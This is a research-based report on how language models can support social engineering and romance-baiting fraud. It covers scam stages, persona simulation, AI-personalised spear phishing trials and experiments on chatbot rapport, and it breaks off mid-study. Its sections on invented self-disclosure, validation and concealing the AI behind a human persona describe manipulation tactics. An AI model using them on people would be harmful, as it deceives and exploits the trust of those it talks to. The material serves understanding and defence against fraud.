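# Social engineering by AI: how language models build rapport, mirror beliefs and keep up personas, and why verification fails against them

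## What social engineering is and how trust is won online

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information. For example, someone who wants a company's payroll records might phone an employee, pose as the IT department and ask for a password, instead of searching the company's software for a flaw. The target is the person the deceiver tries to influence, and the operator is whoever runs the conversation, by hand or through a computer program.

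The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of *social engineering* in its glossary. The narrow ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. A broader one, from NIST's digital identity guidelines, also includes fraud and unauthorised access, and specifies the means: "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". Associating with someone takes time, and the amount varies enormously between frauds.

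Phishers spend almost no time building trust. NIST's *phishing* entry describes it as a digital form of social engineering in which an authentic-looking but bogus email asks for information or sends the reader to a fake website. The false identity, the pretext and the request all arrive together, and the target decides within minutes. A suspicious reader or a mail filter can check the sender's address, the link and the demand in a single email.

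Other frauds build a relationship first. For weeks the operator asks for nothing except conversation, so the target has no demand to examine. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a paper on a system for keeping scammers talking, contrasts these schemes with high-volume scams that usually take less than $2,000 from each victim. According to the paper, operators often never ask for money and instead entice the target into asking to invest.

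British bank data show that such frauds are drawn out. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most of the eight scam types counted in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never come, averaged about 1.5. One romance scam victim made 403 payments over a year and lost more than £72,000, according to *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

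### The three stages of a romance-baiting fraud

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which the fraudster builds a romance or friendship with the target over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Fraudsters call it "pig butchering", comparing the victim to a pig fattened for slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked police and press to drop that name, arguing that it shames victims and deters them from reporting the crime.

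Much of what outsiders know about the daily work of scam operations comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, many of them survivors of trafficking, and five scam victims. It calls the stages of the scam Hook, Line and Sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls them ping (cold contact), zing (rousing emotion) and sting (taking money). The Line is a period of weeks, whereas the zing is an effect on the target that OpenAI notes can occur in the first message, as when a text from an unknown number promises implausible pay for little work. Dividing the scam into periods is more useful for romance-baiting, because the length of the middle period distinguishes this fraud from others.

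**First contact and filtering.** Operators send messages in bulk, such as texts that seem to have reached a wrong number, replies to social media posts and approaches on dating sites. Dating sites are a less common starting point than the name of the fraud suggests. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) examined 2,570 victims' accounts. Of the 1,593 that mentioned where the scammer had made contact, 508 named WhatsApp, about 200 each named Instagram, Telegram and Facebook, and 204 in total named Tinder, Match, Hinge or Plenty of Fish. Some of the WhatsApp total may reflect where the conversation moved to, because operators press promising targets to switch to an encrypted app. They say the switch is for privacy, but it also takes the target beyond the first platform's safeguards.

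In the first few conversations, the operator collects a set list of facts about the target. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that the list comprised name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, and that the team then decided whether to go on. The team considers how much money the person probably has and how open to manipulation they seem, judged by loneliness, eagerness and lack of scepticism. Operators drop people who have limited means, rarely answer or keep voicing doubts. To the target, all this looks like ordinary getting acquainted, and answers that helped in the selection, such as a hobby or a daily schedule, later give the operator something to talk about.

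**Trust-building.** Over the following weeks or months, the operator becomes part of the target's daily life. They send frequent, personal messages that reflect the target's interests and values, and confide an invented private history. The persona, or assumed identity, is usually attractive, well off and self-made, and its details are deliberate. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry who longed for love and sometimes made small investments. The beauty industry suited the role because most men would ask little about it, and because it made her look financially independent and so not after their money. The operator brings up investment late, as advice from someone who has done well, and shows fabricated evidence of the gains. If the target asks for a video call, some operators use face-swapping software or a stand-in for a few minutes.

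**Extraction.** The worker who won the trust now hands the target to a senior colleague. The target opens an account on a fraudulent trading platform, deposits a small sum and sees the balance grow. Often the target can withdraw some of the money, so the platform passes the test that a careful person would make. The scammers then press for larger and more urgent deposits. When the target tries to withdraw a large amount, the platform displays a fee, a frozen account or a system error, each of which requires a further payment. At this point the operator needs to know how much is left to take. In one Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI shut down, daily reports listed an estimated final sum for each target. The fraud ends when the target runs out of money or stops answering, and losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

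### Identity and intent

A person checking a stranger online needs to know whether the stranger is who they claim to be and whether they mean well. A passport scan, a video call or a bank's comparison of names can help check identity, but few tools help judge intent.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent. Suppose a man advertises a used car under his real name and gives the buyer his real bank details. The buyer's bank correctly reports that the name matches the account. The buyer transfers the money, and the seller keeps both the money and the car.

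UK Finance classifies frauds in much the same way. It calls a fraud "malicious redirection" when people mean to pay a legitimate recipient, such as their solicitor, and a criminal diverts the money with false account details. It uses "malicious payee" when the money goes to a correctly identified recipient whose purpose is fraudulent, as in purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. Losses to malicious payees rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Redirection accounted for just under a quarter of losses from payments that customers authorised, down from more than half in 2020.

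UK Finance attributes part of the difference to the available tools. Name checks and warnings during a payment can expose a diverted transfer, but someone who believes the recipient is genuine will probably pay despite the warnings. This explanation is plausible, but the figures cannot prove it. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what happened, so many of the cases logged in 2025 began earlier. The totals also don't separate out frauds that used AI. However, they show that most of this money is now lost to frauds where confirming the recipient's name would not have helped.

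Romance-baiting usually involves lying about both identity and intent, and the lie about intent takes more work. People judge a stranger's intentions largely from his conduct, such as whether he remembers what they told him, wants anything from them, and keeps his word. Scammers use the trust-building stage to produce this evidence. By the time money comes up, the target has seen weeks of apparently disinterested kindness, and soon sees a successful withdrawal as well. Even a real video call at that point would show only that the person on the call matches the photographs.

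### Why long deceptions needed so much labour

Building a false track record by hand is slow. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment on how people form trust by text message, participants were to spend at least fifteen minutes a day with each partner. At fifteen minutes a day, a two-month courtship takes the operator fifteen hours, and the target may never pay. One person can handle dozens of targets at once only by giving each little time and relying on scripts.

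The operator must also write the target's language well enough to pass as a successful professional, which limits whom a given workforce can approach. The operator has to remember what both sides have said, too. A target who mentioned his daughter's surgery on Monday expects a question about it on Thursday, and one who heard that the persona grew up by the sea will notice if it later claims to have grown up in the mountains. With thirty conversations open, this takes record-keeping as much as social skill. Syndicates handled these demands with playbooks, training and large workforces, which included many trafficked and coerced people. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the first two stages.

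Gressel and colleagues report that operators select targets so strictly because building trust takes so much time and labour. The work involved therefore gave some protection to people with modest savings or a habit of answering late, because operators had little reason to spend hours on them. Reducing that work would weaken the protection, even if no single conversation became more persuasive.

### How a language model produces a reply

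A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. At its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on an enormous collection of human writing until the predictions are good. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability:

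$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

Each *w* is a token, meaning a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The expression gives the probability of every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A fifty-word message takes several dozen rounds.

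Turning this into a conversation partner requires little more. The software keeps a transcript in which the user's messages alternate with the model's continuations, so each reply is the next stretch of the transcript. The software also places a standing instruction, which developers call a system prompt, before the first message, where the user does not see it. The system prompt sets out who is speaking, in what manner and under what rules. A shop's system prompt might describe a patient assistant who answers briefly and discusses only orders. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an assistant would write.

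A language model can play a character from a few lines of description because of how it learns to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that nobody can continue a story or a forum thread well without some grasp of the people in it, their aims and their ways of writing. A model therefore learns to simulate a great range of characters, or personas, and further training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and whether anything besides the persona shapes a model's behaviour. Explaining deception by text requires only the more modest claim that models can simulate characters. The invented woman in the beauty business and the shop's assistant are technically the same sort of thing, a description at the head of a transcript followed by replies that fit it.

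Such a character exists only in the text. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object has not chosen one. It generates answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object. Similarly, a persona's sister has no name until someone asks and the model generates one, which is then preserved only in the transcript.

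It therefore matters how much of the transcript the model can take into account. The limit is the context window, which Anthropic's technical documentation *Context windows* describes as a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. Anthropic's larger current models accept up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to the company's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A couple exchanging 3,000 words a day would need more than two months to write as much as one copy. While the conversation fits in the window, the daughter's surgery and the childhood by the sea are both still available when the model writes its next message, and the model can keep track of details this way in any number of conversations at once. It may still miss some of them, because accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. A new conversation starts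 without any of these details unless the software carries over notes or a summary, which may leave out the one that the target remembers.

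## How a language model writes replies that fit the person

A reply fits a person when it is in their language, matches how formally or playfully they write, suits their mood and refers to things that are true of them. A language model can do all of this with ordinary text prediction, because facts about the person in its context window change what it writes.

### How one detail changes a reply

Suppose a woman writes "My basil died again" to a garden centre's chat assistant. If the context window contains only her message and the centre's instructions, the most likely reply would suit any customer, such as a reminder that basil needs sun and does poorly with wet roots.

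Now suppose the window also holds something she mentioned two weeks earlier, that her new flat has a single window and it faces north. The model might write, "Sorry about the basil. Your north-facing window may be too dark for it. Would you like to try mint?" Nobody has retrained the model or told it to mention the window. The only change is in the text on which the model bases its prediction:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) \quad \text{becomes} \quad P(\text{reply} \mid \text{earlier remark},\ \text{message})$$

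When the model's input includes the customer's remark about her flat, words such as "north-facing" and "mint" become more likely in the reply, because the model learned from the writing of people who tend to use such facts when they know them. The reply then looks to the customer as if someone has remembered her flat.

A model matches a person's language, register and mood in the same way. In the text that models learn from, a question in Spanish usually gets an answer in Spanish, and a joke gets a lighter answer than a complaint. If the woman had added that the basil was a present from her late mother, a word of sympathy would be a more likely continuation than a tip about drainage. The same tendency can lead a model to echo a person's opinions.

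### How much a model needs to know

The target supplies many of the facts the model uses during the conversation. An operator can add notes, and some scam workers paste whole chats into a model. Software can also collect facts about the target from public web pages before the first message.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, studied how much public material a model needs to write spear phishing emails, which are phishing emails tailored to a particular person. They had models write such emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 users, and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, because later posts added little new information. Only one or two details in an email, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, came from the user's life. A user's posts named an average of eight or nine distinct people, places, organisations and other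 entities, while an email named between 17 and 50, most of them invented. The researchers never sent the emails to these users, but readers in a separate study found them less suspicious than real phishing emails.

A message can fit its recipient with one or two true details and a lot of plausible invention. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more true details help. They asked 180 working adults in the US for their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, and for a coworker's name and a shared project. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote phishing emails for each person at four levels of detail, from the employer alone to everything the person had provided. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

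The average rating rose from 56.6 at the lowest level of detail to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of responses choosing to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Most of the increase in that share came with the last step, which added the coworker and the project. Adding a job title or a list of duties made no clear difference to it. Among responses that did not choose the link, reporting the email fell from 37% to 28% as detail increased, and deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. This shift matters to employers because deleting an email does not alert anyone else to it.

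According to participants' explanations, personal details helped only when they were correct. Of 329 comments about personalisation, 220 counted in the email's favour and 109 against it. One person who was asked for lesson plans commented, "I don't do lesson plans". A wrong detail may therefore expose an email that would have seemed genuine if it had been vaguer. The tone also had to fit. A casual email convinced someone whose colleagues wrote casually, while others distrusted flattery or a greeting that nobody at their workplace would use.

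### Two field tests of personalised email

People may judge an email differently when they know it is fake than when it arrives during a working day. Two research teams have sent personalised emails to real inboxes and counted the clicks.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The first group received a generic email adapted from ordinary spam, and the second received one written by human phishing experts. For the third group, an automated system searched the web for information about each recipient, wrote a profile and composed an email from it. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but people checked them and could correct them.

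The system's profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described the wrong person. Participants had made the search easier by stating their affiliation and field when they signed up, so the system might misidentify strangers with common names more often. Human help made little difference. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the fourth group, and three-quarters of those edits were small changes of wording. Doing the whole job by hand for four targets took them about 34 minutes per target. The automated system cost about four cents per email.

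In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. A web search on their email addresses found public information about 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 received personalised emails written by AI and 100 received ones written by a human. All other employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by AI.

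| Type of email | Clicks in the test by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the test by Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

The AI emails at Braunschweig cost about $0.03 each to research and write, or $120 for all 4,010 employees with public information. Each took about 45 seconds of computing time, while an email written by hand took seven minutes of an expert's time. At that price and speed, an operator no longer has to decide which targets are worth a personal message.

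*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the personalised AI emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones. This probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked less often. Among employees who did have public information, 6.0% clicked on generic emails written by AI and 4.7% on those written by humans. Compared with those rates, the personalised emails were clicked 1.7 to 2.1 times as often.

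The emails also differed in subject. One generic email was about resetting a password and the other invited people to a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars. Some people may have clicked because the subject was more appealing, whether or not the email fitted them.

Unexpectedly, more public information about an employee did not make the personalised AI emails more effective. Employees with short and medium-length profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of them respectively, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased long profiles and drifted from their subject, so fewer recognisable details reached the email. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email repeated 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with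 long public records may also have learned to ignore invitations from strangers because they receive so many.

### Why the tests disagree about human writers

In the smaller test, AI emails did as well as those written by human experts. At Braunschweig, human-written emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as personalised AI emails. Coincidentally, BIFOLD gives the same ratio for personalised AI emails over generic ones.

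Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team meant by "human-written". The experts in the smaller test wrote a single email, an invitation to a cross-disciplinary research project that would interest many academics, and everyone in that group received it. At Braunschweig, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each of the 100 targets and two minutes writing each email. The smaller test therefore compared individually tailored AI emails with a good template, so it could not show whether AI matches a skilled person who also tailors each message.

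A formatting error also raised the experts' score. It altered the link in 11 of their 24 emails, and eight of those 11 (72%) drew a click. The other 13 emails drew only five clicks (38%). These numbers are too small to be conclusive. Even without the error, 13 clicks from 24 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72% for the true click rate. The test shows convincingly that both kinds of email drew more clicks than generic spam, but it could easily have missed a large difference between the two.

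The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, chiefly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. Czybik's team ran small open models on its own hardware, partly to protect employees' data. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these small models did, so the weakness of the models may explain some of the human lead at Braunschweig.

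Recipients also came to the two tests with different expectations. The smaller test used volunteers, recruited mainly around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", but nobody told them that these would be phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. The Braunschweig employees had regular security training. A week before the first emails, the university warned them of a phishing exercise and told them to delete anything suspicious. It did not ask for their individual consent or let them opt out. These differences help explain why AI emails drew clicks from 54% of people in the smaller test and 10% at Braunschweig. They do not explain why the human author did better at Braunschweig, because the staff who received those emails had the same training and warning.

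Other comparisons suggest that AI is catching up. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier test, with 112 participants, by some of the researchers who ran the smaller test. Emails from the GPT-4 model drew click rates of up to 44%, and those from human experts up to 79%. According to SecurityWeek, Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, found that its AI-written emails were 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023, but 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat, so its figures deserve some caution, but the direction is plausible. The Braunschweig test and the three other 2026 studies with personalized emails all used older models, so they probably understate how well current ones write.

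### What a click measures

A click shows that a message was plausible or interesting enough for someone to open a link, but not that they believed the sender, let alone that they would have typed in a password or sent money. A few of the Braunschweig employees who clicked on a personalised AI email answered a survey about it. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong, and their strongest motive was curiosity. The answers are too few to generalise from, but they show that some people click while suspicious.

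Nobody has good figures for how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss. To estimate the profits from phishing, Heiding and colleagues used the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry. They also assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. An attacker paid the world's average wage would then recover the cost of building an automated system after about 2,800 targets at the highest rate, or about 46,000 at the lowest. The claim that AI makes phishing far more profitable therefore depends heavily on conversion rates taken from legitimate businesses.

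Both field tests also stop at the first message. In a conversation, the model can use the target's replies. If someone replies that they never write lesson plans, the correction enters the context window and the model can take it into account in its next message. A mistake that would have ruined a single email may then require only an apology. But a longer exchange also gives the target more chances to notice a contradiction or ask an awkward question, so we can't predict from click rates for single emails how a conversation would turn out.

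Researchers often test whole conversations by using a second model in place of the human target. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model played the scammer and another the victim. Human experts checked the outcomes. Such simulations can show which tactics a model tries as a conversation develops and how another model responds, but not how often people would give in, because a simulated victim has no savings to lose and has not spent a month feeling lonely and waiting for messages.

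### Why the old warning signs have lost value

People have long learned to spot phishing by its bad grammar, generic greetings and irrelevant references. These signs appeared because correct, personal writing took skill and time. A fraudster working in a foreign language made mistakes, and one who sent the same email to a million people could not greet each by name or mention their work. With a language model, a fraudster can produce correct, personal text with little effort, so such text is now much weaker evidence that the sender is honest.

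Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 95% of genuine emails are free of language errors, but only 40% of fraudulent ones are. Finding no errors should then lower a reader's estimate of the odds of fraud, because it multiplies them by

$$\frac{P(\text{no errors} \mid \text{fraud})}{P(\text{no errors} \mid \text{genuine})} = \frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 0.42$$

If fraudsters use language models until 95% of their emails are free of errors, the same share as genuine emails, the ratio becomes 1 and correct grammar provides no information. Errors also stop being a warning sign. When 60% of fraudulent emails and 5% of genuine ones contain errors, finding errors multiplies the odds of fraud by 12. When both rates are 5%, it leaves the odds unchanged. Real fraud lies somewhere between these two cases, so errors are still a reason for suspicion, but correct writing is little reassurance.

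Correcting language seems to be one of attackers' main uses for these models. Hao, the lead author of a study of spam and phishing, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. The FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that the technology can correct mistakes that might otherwise alert a victim, and that machine translation helps foreign criminals write to Americans. Report Fraud, the British police's fraud reporting service, still lists spelling mistakes and emails that do not use the recipient's name as warning signs, although it cautions that AI is making fakes more convincing.

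Generic greetings have become a less useful warning sign for the same reason as errors. A personalised email costs three or four cents, so an operator has little reason to write "Dear customer". Wrong personal details remain a more useful sign, because automated research still makes mistakes. A system that profiles the wrong person may congratulate the target on a paper someone else wrote. But there are no such mistakes to notice when the research is accurate, and in a conversation the target may supply the missing facts.

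Participants in Francia and colleagues' survey had other reasons to doubt the emails. Of their 161 comments on what an email asked them to do, 123 counted against it, often because it asked for a password or because their employer would not make such a request by email. Of their 62 comments on the channel, 58 were negative. One person would have looked for a shared document in the office's messaging software instead of following an emailed link. Better writing does not remove these reasons for doubt, because they come from what the sender wants and how the sender can reach the target.

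## How automated conversation builds rapport

Rapport is a feeling of closeness and ease between two people that makes them more willing to grant each other's requests. An accurate detail may persuade someone to open a stranger's first message, but romance-baiting needs the target to keep replying for weeks and come to care about the other person. People usually become close by confiding in each other, finding that the other person listens and sympathises, and talking often. A language model can write personal disclosures and sympathetic replies, and can do so as often as the target wants to talk. Two experiments published in 2026 compared the closeness and trust people felt with language models and with human partners.

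### Confidences that invite confidences

Self-disclosure means telling someone about one's feelings, history and private life, whether truthfully or not. According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973, relationships deepen as people disclose a wider range of things (breadth) and more private things (depth). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides depth into four levels to test how chatbots respond to it. In its examples, a product designer mentions sketches for a new device, then a love of handling prototypes, then doubts about wanting a promotion, and finally a tight chest and the feeling of being a fraud.

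Disclosure tends to be reciprocal. *Personally speaking*, a paper on conversational assistants, defines reciprocity as answering a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. If a new acquaintance admits she is afraid of losing her job, replying with a remark about the weather would seem cold, so the other person admits a worry too. Each exchange makes it feel natural to share something slightly more personal.

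In 1997, Arthur Aron and colleagues turned this into a laboratory method called the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. *MATE* (2025), a study of empathy in language models, reproduces a version that starts with whom the person would like as a dinner guest and soon moves to what they are most grateful for.

People also reciprocate with machines. *Disclosure decisions* describes an experiment from 2000 in which a computer gave users a fact about itself before each personal question. For example, it said that it rarely ran at its full speed of 266 MHz, then asked about the user's biggest disappointment in life. Users who received these facts disclosed more than users who received only the questions, even though a fact like processor speed is not intimate.

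Later results with chatbots vary. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's disclosures led users to disclose more, but notes that the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites another experiment, in which even deep, reciprocal disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. One possible reason is that users know a chatbot has no personal past, a problem that a persona passing for human does not have.

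Someone who talks about his divorce shows trust, because the listener could mock him or repeat the story. An invented divorce carries no such risk, but the target's reply is probably true and gives the operator something to use later. A model can invent within seconds a similar experience for whatever the target brings up, and adjust how much it reveals to match how much the target has just revealed.

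### Attention and validation

Sharing something personal brings people closer only if the listener responds well. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* explains this with the intimacy process model, a theory in which closeness grows when a reply makes the person sharing feel understood, validated and cared for. Validation means treating someone's feelings as reasonable. If a man writes that he snapped at his son after a bad day, a validating reply might mention the bad day and the son, and add that most parents would recognise the guilt.

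Language models can easily write attentive, warm replies. The whole message is in the context window, so the model can respond to each part of it, whereas a tired person may skim. Training as a helpful assistant also makes warmth and patience likely. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites evidence that people disclose more to listeners who seem warm and don't judge them, and a model can write that way as readily for the twentieth complaint as for the first.

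Some models make conversations more emotional than their developers want. In a 119-person pilot for *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of people seeking relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) noticed that the model sometimes did this and changed its instructions to prevent it.

What a user has confided also affects a model's later replies. Kwok and colleagues gave models the same message after different simulated conversations. The replies varied with how much deep disclosure had come before, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. Some of the difference remained several turns after the user had returned to lighter subjects.

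Validation can also disarm a suspicious target. One victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing a scammer's offer of help with investing because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. Arguing about the risk might have ended the relationship, but praising the refusal kept the conversation going and let the scammer make a smaller request.

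### Constant availability

A scam worker with dozens of conversations open must leave most targets waiting. Software can answer every target within minutes, at any hour, and can message first when one goes quiet. This matters because closeness depends partly on how often people talk. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form.

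Repeated contact may build rapport more than personal knowledge does. In the main study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The model had summaries of some participants' earlier conversations or of their answers to a long questionnaire about their lives, and no personal information about the others. Repeated conversations changed how close people felt to the model more than personalisation did. A persona that poses as human still needs some memory, because forgetting every conversation would seem very strange in a friend.

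In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style that included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

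On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions made people feel 10.3 points more understood than the versions that avoided a relationship. They also made people 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. A moderate level of relationship-seeking worked best, and the most intensely friendly version appealed less.

Not all of these effects grew with time. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. People can therefore become more attached to a conversation partner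 while enjoying the conversations less, and attachment alone may be enough for a fraudster to exploit.

Participants in both studies knew they were talking to AI, and the models were not trying to get anything from them. The results show how repeated conversation affects people, but not how a model compares with a human when people don't know it is AI.

### Closeness from answers written in advance

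In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison using a text version of the Fast Friends procedure. Their 492 participants were students in Germany aged 18 to 35. Each answered eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some participants got small-talk questions, while others got "deep-talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory or what they value in a friend.

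The partners' answers were all prepared in advance. The researchers had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory and used those of three men and three women. They generated the AI answers in February 2024 with PaLM 2, a Google model. In a one-sentence prompt that didn't mention warmth or openness, they instructed it to invent six students and answer the questions as each of them. Random pauses of a few seconds made the exchange seem live.

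Every answer therefore existed before the participant typed anything. The AI could not adapt to participants, mirror their beliefs, remember what they had said or comfort them, so none of these abilities can explain the results. If the AI answers created more closeness, the cause must be in the answers themselves.

In the first of two studies, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. They rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the partner, which overlapped to different degrees. They did this first after three warm-up questions about name, home and field of study, and again at the end. Each starting score below is the final score minus the average increase.

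| Questions | Source of answers | Starting score | Final score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Human | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
| Small talk | AI | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Deep talk | Human | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Deep talk | AI | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |

After deep talk, final closeness was 0.63 points higher with the AI answers than with the human answers (p = 0.028), or about a third of a standard deviation. The source of the answers accounted for about 3% of the variation in closeness. The researchers had expected people to feel closer to human partners, especially after deep talk. After small talk, closeness was 0.51 points higher with the human answers, but not significantly so (p = 0.091). The contrast between the two kinds of talk was significant (p = 0.005).

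The starting scores weaken this result. Everyone read AI-written answers to the warm-up questions, so the groups had the same experience before they first rated closeness. Yet the group that later read AI answers to deep questions already scored 0.37 points higher than the group that later read human ones. This difference must be due to chance, and it makes up more than half of the final gap. Closeness then rose only 0.26 points more in the AI group, which is not statistically significant (p is about 0.16, based on the standard errors implied by the reported tests).

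Kleinert and colleagues committed to comparing final scores before they collected the data, so they did not pick this measure to get a striking result. They argue that first impressions from the warm-up are part of the relationship, and that subtracting them would remove some of what they wanted to measure. But this doesn't explain a difference between groups that had the same warm-up. Adjusting for starting scores would probably put the AI's advantage between 0.26 and 0.63 points.

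The finding that AI answers created about as much closeness as human ones is better supported. The researchers found practically equal increases in closeness when they combined the results for small talk and deep talk. A model that is now more than two years old, with one sentence of instruction and no ability to respond, built closeness about as well as a group of real students.

### How much self-disclosure explains

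Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in deep talk to self-disclosure. They measured it with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life as a share of all words. AI answers scored 38.0 and human answers 32.3 (p = 0.002). Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, but disclosure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. Participants also disclosed slightly more when their partner did, which is consistent with reciprocity.

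The explanation is plausible. People hold back with strangers because they might regret what they say, and the students in the laboratory expected their answers to go to another person in the room. A model has no such reason to hold back. When it answers as a student with a treasured memory, it will probably produce a full and emotional account of that memory.

But the evidence for this explanation comes from only 12 sets of answers, six by people and six by AI. The AI answers may also have been clearer, kinder or more vivid, and any of these qualities would correlate with both higher disclosure and greater closeness. Counting words is also a crude measure of intimacy, since "I was happy with my friends" contains several of the counted words but reveals very little. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to vary disclosure while keeping the author and style the same.

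Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026), a press release about the research, attributes the difference to self-disclosure without qualification. It also says that a person or a chatbot responded to participants' answers, which wrongly implies that the partners were reacting to those answers.

The second study tested what happens when people believe their partner is an AI. It used only deep-talk questions and had 334 participants, including 164 from the first study. Some participants who read human answers believed an AI had written them, and some who read AI answers believed a human had. Participants who thought their partner was an AI reported less closeness (3.72 versus 4.17, p = 0.028) and wrote answers that were about 8% shorter. They still felt roughly one point closer to their partner at the end than at the start.

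In the study, people felt closer to a partner they believed to be human, so an operator gains by hiding the AI. This matters more for fraud than the claim in the article's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". That claim goes beyond the data, because the effect of the label did not differ significantly between AI and human answers (p = 0.155).

Feeling close to someone is also different from doing what they ask. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

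### A week of texting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues tested both trust and compliance in live conversations. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its contacts, but 10 withdrew, leaving 22. They told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, without knowing that one partner was a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

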